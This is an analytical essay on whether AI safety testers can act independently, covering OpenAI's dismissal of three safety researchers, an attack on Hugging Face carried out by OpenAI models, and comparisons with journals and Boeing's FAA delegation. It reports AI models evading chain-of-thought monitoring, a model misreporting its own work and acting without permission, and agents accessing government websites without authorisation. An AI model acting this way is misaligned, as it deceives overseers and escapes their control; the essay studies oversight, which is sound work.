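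### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to supervise through their chain of thought. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on the same investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

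The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information described a technique behind Astra that reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

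OpenAI was interested in their contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found the chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

Disappearing messages look bad in a leak inquiry, but many people use them out of habit. Greenblatt also worked for Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed, along with METR, to examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. The deleted messages might have shown whether the conversations were harmless, so their loss now hurts both sides.

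### OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' answers

OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. On the day of the dismissals, it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, it called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

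The researchers gave their side on 8 October in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council.

They say they did not leak the information to The Information and don't know who did. They add that they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people can't monitor. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of that leak, even though it reportedly prompted the inquiry. An employer looking for the source of one leak can discover a different breach in good faith. It can also use the search as a pretext, since anyone who reads enough private messages will probably find a broken rule.

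Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. It gave him no details. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it also said the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That wording suggests the work with METR was at least part of the complaint.

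Balesni says that in his last call with the company, it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he had coordinated his cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

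Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use that inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. Her messages and the executive's arrived in one combined inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. If her account is accurate, firing her seems harsh, but OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons too.

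The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to correct what they believe is a mistake.

### Which facts would settle it?

Both sides agree that Korbak spoke to METR for the company, and Wang admits opening the email. The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three. OpenAI says it acted over the handling of information, but Balesni called the firings "pretextual" in a post quoted by NPR. Chan reported that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

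The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They write that Korbak tried to follow the policies "as they then stood", which leaves open whether the company has since tightened them. OpenAI could probably settle much of this by publishing the policy, its date and a general description of the breach, none of which would reveal how Astra works.

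The number of phones the security team asked to see also matters. If it checked 50 people who knew about Astra's design and dismissed three, the inquiry looks like an ordinary leak hunt. If it checked only three people, and all of them favoured more openness with outsiders, the researchers' suspicion becomes much more reasonable.

OpenAI had grounds to worry about its secrets. Besides the leak, police arrested one of its engineers that autumn on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, which the engineer denies. OpenAI also tolerates some dissent. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition calling for slower development, and the company does not appear to have dismissed anyone for signing. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, later called for a slowdown too, so the signatories' position was close to his public one. Unlike most of the signatories, the three worked closely with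 outside organisations.

Korbak was apparently free to investigate why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and to reach a finding, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI stopped him. OpenAI's stated complaint is about what he and his colleagues did with sensitive information. Sharing findings with outsiders is a journal editor's job, but an AI company can treat it as a breach of trust.

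No independent review of the dismissals appears to be public. The only known investigation is OpenAI's own. METR declined to comment to NPR. The board's Safety and Security Committee received the letter and could have asked for a review, though its members belong to the organisation that fired the staff. OpenAI has not publicly said who made the decision. Korbak says the company's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, though the head of safety may not have made the decision. Korbak says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

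### What the dismissals may have done to everyone else

The letter is mostly about the people who stayed. The three say the firings, and the rumours that followed, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They no longer work there and are hardly neutral, but the effect they describe is plausible.

The tester in the earlier example keeps quiet whenever the chance of dismissal is above 5%. This tester might think that an ordinary conversation with an outside evaluator has a 10% chance of breaking some rule, and that OpenAI would dismiss 20% of people who broke it. The risk of dismissal is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so the tester has the conversation. After October, the tester might raise the 20% estimate to 60%. The risk is then 6%, and the tester stays silent even though the conversation was probably allowed.

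OpenAI could undo this without becoming more lenient. If clear written rules cut the chance of an accidental breach from 10% to 3%, the risk would fall to 1.8%. The researchers asked for such rules, and for OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and honour its promise to admit outside evaluators. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI has since said it remains committed to outside evaluators. But staff can't tell from agreement in principle whether they may send a particular message.

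On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. The letter can't compel OpenAI to reply, but a full answer would be the first official account of what the three are supposed to have done.

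The word "whistleblower" doesn't quite fit the three, because a whistleblower normally discloses something an employer wants to hide, and they deny giving confidential information to outsiders. If they are telling the truth, OpenAI punished them for contact that was allowed. Even if OpenAI is right, they may have acted for the sake of safety, and the harder question would then be when that excuses breaking a confidentiality rule.

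OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Aschenbrenner had first removed the confidential parts, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028. Again, the employer alleged a leak, the researcher described normal collaboration, and outsiders could not check either account.

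### Warnings that didn't change the decision

In their letter, the House members made another accusation, which may be more important than the firings. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

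If the report is right, the employees reached the right people, who considered the warning and put the schedule first. Nobody needed to suppress a finding or dismiss anyone. OpenAI's later work gives the warning some support. In late October the company said that when it replayed the attack through its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers can more easily build a monitor to catch an attack they have already seen, so the real warning time might have been shorter, but better monitoring would probably have helped.

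Casar had written to OpenAI about its security before. According to the lawmakers, the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings. Those warnings had not changed the tests, and the lawmakers learned of them only later.

OpenAI has admitted to a smaller case of this kind. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because automatic tests and trials with users looked good. The testers had only an impression to set against those results, which left them poorly placed to argue for a delay. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch and called the launch the wrong decision.

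A company can also publish a finding and release the model anyway. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, whose system card disclosed that the model could sometimes evade monitoring. This is better than hiding the result, since outsiders can at least argue with the decision. But they can't tell from the card whether any testers thought the result should have stopped the release.

### People who left in disagreement

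Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic. He had complained about OpenAI's priorities and resources but did not allege that it had suppressed a particular result.

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, had written the paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She said she would arrange to leave unless Google explained why. Google treated this as a resignation with immediate effect, while Gebru says the company fired her.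 Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that she and her colleagues had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an attempt to suppress a finding. It failed, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in 2021. Two of the paper's authors worked at the University of Washington, so Google could not have withdrawn it by giving orders to its own staff.

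Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to the decision. OpenAI's models carried out that attack, and Coxon was objecting to the whole race to build more capable systems, so the resignation is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats its testers' findings.

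In the best-known response from inside Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, conceded that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's position. His response shows that people who take the danger very seriously can still disagree about whether to stay. Someone may stay in the hope of making the models safer, even though they could speak more freely if they left.

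David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Both statements can be true. OpenAI does sometimes slow down, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can delay a model and still have a culture that makes arguing for the delay exhausting.

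### When the safety finding won

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

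News reports disagree about how much OpenAI gave up. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the decision as a delay. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. If Zeff is right, OpenAI lost a finished product but probably not much of its lead. A safety team will find it easier to stop a model when the next one is only weeks or months away.

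Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but neither report identifies who made it. Jain may have decided alone, or executives may have decided and asked Jain to present it. The difference matters a lot for judging the team's authority, because in the second case the executives could have released the model despite the same test results.

The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont links this to the company's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence that testers have influence, because internal tests led the company to stop the model before the public had used it.

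At Anthropic, the nearest equivalent is the decision in spring 2026 to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's safety framework didn't require. Anthropic has not published who made that decision. It had followed its rules more directly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Its policy gave that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

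In Google's clearest case, from around 2020, the unhappy employees were engineers who wanted to release the experimental chatbot they had built. *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that executives refused more than once, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the engineers left to found their own company. Google kept the chatbot mostly private until early 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Executives had backed caution for years, but it became much harder to defend once a competitor had a popular product.

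Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have announced a cancellation like that of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. Their testers may have found nothing as serious, or the companies may have fixed problems earlier in training, before there was a launch to cancel.

### Why departures dominate the record

Researchers who resign in protest often want people to know, but other outcomes are less likely to become public. A researcher who persuades a manager to retrain a model has no reason to tell a journalist and probably isn't allowed to. People who decide not to mention a worrying result don't announce that decision either.

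The public record of these clashes could be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety staff at a company have 100 serious concerns in a year. The company fixes the problem in 40 cases, and the employee decides not to press the point in another 40. In 15 cases executives overrule the employee, who stays, and the last five end in a resignation or dismissal. If outsiders hear about all five departures, three of the fixes and one of the overruled warnings, departures make up five of the nine cases they know about, or 56%, but only 5% of all cases.

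If the company becomes more intimidating and four of the five people who would have left keep quiet instead, the public record shrinks to five cases with one departure. The company then looks healthier, even though its staff speak up less.

Legal agreements can have the same effect. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. Anyone counting public complaints from before then would miss people who had signed.

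Even a known departure may not reveal a disagreement. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who left that year, including the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Some of them may have left after losing an argument, while others may just have wanted a different job. Two years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. That many departures are harder to explain as ordinary career moves, but Kokotajlo had left too and was estimating from outside the company.

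Companies also choose which successes to announce, and they have little reason to publicize routine fixes. OpenAI gets more press than its competitors, which may partly explain why it appears in so many of these cases. The small number of public clashes at Google in 2026 could mean that its testers usually get the changes they ask for, or that they have stopped asking for them.

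## Where does the comparison with journals fail?

Outsiders can't tell whether Google's testers are content or have stopped asking for changes. Changes at a journal are easier to see, because the editor's name is on the masthead and readers notice when it changes. If an AI company moved a tester to another project, only colleagues would know, so the move could frighten them as much as a dismissal would, without the bad publicity. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 did become public, but they involved three researchers at once, all willing to sign an open letter.

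The two jobs differ in several other ways too. Most of the differences make independence harder for a safety team, though a few help.

### Judging the owner's own product

Most papers submitted to the society of surgeons' journal come from outsiders and don't affect what surgeons earn. Suppose the journal receives 500 manuscripts a year and ten of them threaten the society's interests. The society wants the editor to be strict with the other 490, because weak papers would hurt the journal's reputation. The editor can build a record of fair decisions on those, and any interference with the remaining ten will look odd by comparison.

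The most serious difference is probably that a safety team tests little besides its employer's models. Almost any unfavourable result could cause delays or cost the company money, so the team, unlike journal editors, does not have many neutral cases in which to prove its independence.

The company's stake does help in one way, because it gives executives a selfish reason to want bad news before a launch. If the society buries the trial, the harm falls on patients, who may never find out. But an AI company that releases a faulty model may have to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and customers may sue or leave. This incentive is weaker for a danger such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because most of the damage would fall on people who have nothing to do with the company.

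A safety team that only advises has less power than an editor, but it may find it easier to write an honest report. Executives can tolerate a blunt finding they are free to ignore. If the same finding automatically delayed a launch, they would care much more about who wrote it and how. A company that gave its testers a veto would therefore also have to protect them better.

### Taking a finding elsewhere

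If one journal rejects a paper, the researchers can send it to another. Suppose the owners of three journals dislike a trial, and each has a 50% chance of keeping it out. If they act independently, the trial stays unpublished only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A safety tester at an AI company has one employer, so the same 50% chance would keep a finding unpublished half the time.

Outsiders can sometimes rediscover a problem once the model is on sale, but by then the company has already made the decision that the finding should have influenced. They also can't normally examine the version without safeguards, or a model that the company uses only internally.

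AI companies also have security reasons to withhold findings, which journal owners rarely have, so a tester can't treat every refusal to publish as suppression. But executives can give the same reasons for withholding a result that is merely embarrassing, and no one can check their claim without seeing the result. This makes independence harder to protect and verify. The company need not be the only judge of what stays secret, though, since a finding can be too dangerous to publish and still safe to show to a regulator.

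Editors who resign can do much the same work at a rival journal, as the editors of *Lingua* did. But safety testers who resign lose access to the company's models, so they can't repeat a test or check whether the company fixed what they found. Competitors do want to hire them, which is an advantage most editors don't have. Still, a good offer elsewhere protects testers' careers more than their ability to pursue or disclose what they found, because the new employer has different models and the old one can still enforce a confidentiality agreement.

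### A reply on behalf of the comparison

Someone who likes the comparison could accept all of this and still argue that journals wrote their rules on editorial freedom for papers that touched the owners' own interests, not for the 490 harmless manuscripts. Owners were most dangerous in those cases, as when the American Diabetes Association blocked articles about its own conduct. The editors were then judging the organization that controlled their jobs, and it had reasons to object that were unrelated to the articles' quality. Safety testers are in that position nearly every working day.

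This is a good answer to the objection that journals mostly judge outsiders' work. It suggests that the owner's quieter methods, such as choosing the staff and setting the deadlines, should matter even more at an AI company, which has a reason to use them all the time. It is less convincing about remedies. The deputy editors of *Diabetes Care* could post the blocked articles on a public server, but a tester who posted a confidential finding there might help an attacker and would probably break the law or a contract.

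The reply also excludes thousands of routine editorial decisions, leaving only a few dozen public disputes as evidence. Some of those, like Wiley's with Robert Goodin, weren't about a particular finding. It would help to look at an industry in which employees routinely judge their own company's product and mistakes can kill people.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the checking. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009. Boeing employees known as unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries.

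Under an older system, the employees had a closer connection to the regulator. The FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact there. Under the new system, Boeing chose the unit members, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer said people under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. That fear had pushed them to be strict, but once Boeing made the appointments, it could push them to be lenient.

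The FAA also had few people to supervise the arrangement. Its Boeing office had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 unit members, or more than 60 for each engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, a new version of the company's best-selling airliner. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

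Unit members resemble AI safety testers more than journal editors do. They judge their employer's product, use confidential information and work to the company's schedule. But they are in a stronger position than most AI testers, because they apply written government standards and act with a regulator's authority. If an owner can pressure them anyway, an AI company can probably pressure a safety team protected only by the company's own policy.

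### Pressure and silence on the 737 MAX

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of work to certify the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% (about 200) perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

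People who felt pressure may have been more likely to answer the survey, or they may have been too nervous to answer. If the unit already had about 1,500 members, around a third of them replied. Even if none of the others had felt pressure, about 14% of the whole unit would have. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant issue. Boeing's chief executive instead emphasised that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report it. Both figures can be right, since people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

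Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, played a central part in both crashes.

Some unit members had noticed parts of the problem years earlier, but this information never reached the FAA. In 2016 one of them asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft. Boeing looked into it, decided that the software broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. Another asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. Several unit members also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had found the result "catastrophic".

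The FAA could remain unaware of these employees' concerns without anyone threatening them, because colleagues explained the concerns away and no rule specifically required unit members to pass them on. An international team that reviewed the certification for the FAA also found that Boeing's procedures made it hard for unit members to contact the regulator directly. The team saw signs of undue pressure, but the survey can't show whether pressure kept these employees silent.

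The regulator's own staff felt pressure too. In a survey of the FAA's safety organisation that ended in early 2020, 56% of respondents who certified aircraft thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees responded, so the percentage is rough, but the survey suggests that a tester who reaches an outside authority may still lose to an executive who knows that authority's managers.

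### What Congress changed in 2020

In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing, accusing it of unduly pressuring the agency's designees at a plant in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). Congress passed stronger protections that December.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* now prohibits supervisors at an airliner manufacturer from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so may personally have to pay a civil penalty. The associations' recommendations give journal editors no comparable protection. But the law defines interference fairly narrowly, covering "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as harassment or threats, and other duties that conflict with the employee's work for the FAA. It may well not cover a manager who quietly passes over a strict engineer for promotion.

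Under the law, complaints also go to the company first. A unit member reports interference to a designated office at the manufacturer, which investigates and sends the FAA the report and the results of its investigation. The FAA does learn of the complaint, but the company writes the first account of it.

Since January 2022, new members have needed the FAA's approval to join the unit, and the FAA can withdraw that approval at any time, according to the U.S. Code. Boeing still proposes the candidates, so it could leave out anyone it expects to be difficult. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to communicate with unit members, according to the statute as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. This restores some of the direct contact that the 2009 arrangement had reduced.

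Conditions at Boeing then seem to have improved somewhat. HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of a sample of Boeing employees questioned by the FAA in 2021 raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. The following year, Boeing commissioned an outside firm to survey its unit members, and 71% replied. The Spokesman-Review reports that 49% said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* adds that 24% had some concern about retaliation, down from 37% in 2019. In a unit of 1,000 people, that would be about 170 respondents. Like Davis and Müllner's survey of journal editors, these surveys missed anyone the owner had already pushed out.

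The law also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who loses work first in a downturn. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. An engineer's ordinary company supervisor, who had a say over the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms were working, Boeing didn't provide any.

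A dispute that became public the same year shows how hard it is to prove quieter forms of retaliation. SPEEA, the union for Boeing's engineers, said that two unit members had resisted heavy pressure from the company and then received damaging performance reviews. According to SPEEA (2024), Boeing gave the FAA a report on the matter but refused to show it to the union. This is only the union's account. Bad reviews can reflect bad work, and without the report the union was less able to show that these reviews did not.

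Boeing employees haven't stopped applying open pressure either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule. That happened between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after the law passed. The case is evidence that the law didn't prevent interference, but that the regulator could discover it and punish the company.

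The latest evidence is more favourable to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, so it announced that Boeing could resume issuing all of them from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

This is close to an experiment on whether a company's own employees judge as well as outsiders, which the research on journals lacks. But it tested a fairly easy case, because inspectors were checking finished aircraft against an approved design and everyone knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The aircraft also came from the same factories in both sets of weeks, so their quality might have been similar whoever signed the certificates. The MCAS failure happened at a much earlier stage, when engineers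 had to judge whether a new design was dangerous. AI testers spend more of their time on questions like that.

### Which lessons need a journal?

Some lessons from journals depend on things that only journals have. Editors can threaten to take their authors elsewhere, and *CMAJ*'s editors could criticise its owner in the journal itself. Unit members at Boeing and AI testers have neither option. An editor's full authority over publication is also a poor model for AI testers, at least for findings that would help an attacker.

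Journal editors and Boeing's unit members can both suffer when the owner decides their pay or their future, even though federal law protects the unit members and most editors have only a contract. Formal rules also achieve less than intended when the owner runs the process. The Canadian Medical Association abolished the committee it was supposed to consult, and Boeing changed its reporting lines on paper before some of its engineers noticed any difference. Two industries can't prove a rule for every employer, but it would be surprising if AI companies were an exception.

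Aircraft certification also shows a risk that the journal cases don't, which is that people may not report a problem unless they have a duty to. Journal rules mostly protect an editor's freedom to speak, on the assumption that an editor with something to say will want to publish it. At Boeing, several people knew about the slow response in the simulator but had no specific duty to tell the regulator, so the information stayed inside the company. An AI tester could easily be in the same position with a result that looks alarming but doesn't cross any threshold in the safety framework. Protecting that tester from retaliation would help only if the tester had already decided to raise the result.

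The regulator's independence can fail too. FAA employees told the FAA's expert panel that in some cases their own managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either.

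## Can outside evaluators working inside the company supply the missing independence?

Boeing's unit members work for Boeing but act for the FAA. Unlike them, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting in autumn 2026 work for another organisation, so the AI company can't cut their pay or pass them over for promotion. But they have no regulator's authority, and they can examine only what the company agrees to show them.

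### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every leading AI company to start by giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

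Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. The pledge therefore covered the freedom to reach a finding and to publish it, but gave evaluators no say over whether Anthropic releases a model.

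On the same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Both chief executives were under pressure because Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public.

The attack also strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the behaviour that led to the attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show whether the company monitors every copy that its own staff use.

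"Employee-like access" is a vague promise, though. No employee of a large company can open every file, but employees can search old messages, ask a colleague an awkward question over lunch and come across projects nobody had mentioned to them. An evaluator who receives a list of documents can check those documents carefully and never learn what was missing from the list.

### What the evaluators can examine

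Anthropic announced its first agreement six days after the essay, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

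On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of AI models). The table draws on the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the long extracts from OpenAI's terms in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

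| Company and evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's |
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models, training records and researchers, for four months |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
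| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |

OpenAI agrees on a subject with each evaluator in advance. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo could find any of these claims false, which makes testing them better than a general invitation to look around. But the scope excludes other questions, so no evaluator would be responsible for finding out, for example, whether executives had ignored a warning from their own staff.

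METR has more freedom within its subject. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to run, as long as it stays within the one training run.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Internal safety teams have no comparable public record of refused requests.

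OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will handle valuable secrets. But OpenAI could easily cite a conflict of interest to reject a former OpenAI safety researcher, who would know where to look.

### From approval to redaction

Outside evaluators worked under tighter publication rules a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contracts required written approval before publication and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. One also made its own terms confidential, so an evaluator might have needed permission to tell readers what they were.

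In October 2025, METR published a note on its review of OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. METR made 17 recommendations about the method, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

One urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model as "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but it did not share them. METR's note originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft on this point. METR disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had asked it to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. METR removed it and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

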